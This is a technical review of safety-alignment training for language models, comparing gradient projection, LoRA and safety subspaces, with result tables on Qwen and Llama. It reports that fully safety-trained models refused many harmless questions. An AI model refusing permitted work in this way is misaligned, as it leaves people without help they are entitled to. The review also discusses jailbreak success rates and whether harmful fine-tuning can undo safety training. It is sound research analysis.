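Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, project the safety gradient. Every few steps, they compute the gradient of the prediction loss on small samples of general data, one sample for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. With an orthonormal basis $U$ of these reference gradients, they replace the safety gradient $g$ by

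$$\tilde g=g-UU^\top g.$$

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference gradient points along (1, 0), projection leaves (0, 4) for the update. A small enough step at right angles to a loss's gradient leaves that loss unchanged, so the update improves safety without affecting the reference losses. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger steps or other losses. DPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.35% on the factual test SimpleQA when the basis was updated regularly, but only 1.5% when it was fixed at the start, which was no better than without projection.

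The table averages the individual scores on four safety tests and six tests of general ability. Training consisted of SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples:

| Model and training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
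| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general data mixed in | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection kept the safety gains and recovered most of the lost ability. Mixing in general data preserved about as much ability but lost much of the safety.

Sun and colleagues summarize these results by the average gain over the starting model, which rose with projection from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. This measure is misleading because it averages relative changes, so the plain averages are a better guide. About 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points for Qwen, and all of those for Llama, come from SimpleQA, where scores rose from 0.5% to 3.0% and from 0.3% to 3.3%.

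Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, got a similar benefit without any projection. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, using 4,000 safety examples and no general data, and compared LoRA with updating all the weights:

| Model and training | Jailbreak success (WildJailbreak) | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
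| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

On Mistral-7B, LoRA cut jailbreak success from 56.7% to 7.2%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

Llama's score of 9.3% on MMLU after full training suggests that it was refusing to answer many questions, because a model that had lost its knowledge would guess and score about 25%. Mou and colleagues treat the damage from full training as forgetting, but they also found that the fully trained models often refused harmless requests. LoRA may therefore have helped mainly by limiting how far refusal spread.

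Their explanation is geometric. They measured the largest inner product between the eight strongest input directions of each weight change and the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. Two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.04 to 0.06, so LoRA's near-orthogonality is roughly what chance would produce. The full-training result is more informative because it shows that full training changes the directions the model already uses most.

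Hidden states gave more direct evidence. LoRA often changed the weights more than full training did, but it moved the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The circuit breaker loss trains the model to produce the same pattern.

### Are safety subspaces distinct?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to contradict all this. They took the weight change that turns a base model into an aligned one, or into a safety-tuned one, and extracted its strongest directions. If these directions were specific to safety, a developer could use them to filter out the harmful part of any later fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters:

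- Keeping only the part of a later update that lies along these directions made mathematics training more effective than random directions did, but it made harmful training more effective too.
- After training on data with 20% harmful examples, removing these directions from the update reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.
- In the aligned models, the updates from mathematics and from harmful training overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.
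- The main directions of the hidden states for harmful prompts overlapped with those for mathematics prompts, sometimes more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other.

The weight results of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with those of Mou and colleagues. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the strongest directions of the existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare it with the updates that other training produces. A safety update can avoid the strongest existing directions and still share directions with updates from later training.

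Gradient projection does not require a separate safety subspace either. It removes one or two directions from a gradient with billions of dimensions, and there would be nothing to remove if safety and general ability did not overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that a fixed filter can block harmful fine-tuning and let useful fine-tuning through. Orthogonality can therefore make safety training less damaging to general ability without making its effects harder to undo. The natural test would be hostile fine-tuning, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Mou and colleagues report how well their models resist it.

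The activation result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ponkshe and colleagues compare the directions along which hidden states vary most, but harmful and harmless text can share all of those and still differ consistently along a direction with less variation. Zou and colleagues found such a difference with a linear probe. Using the probe to stop harmful answers cut average attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 9.0%.
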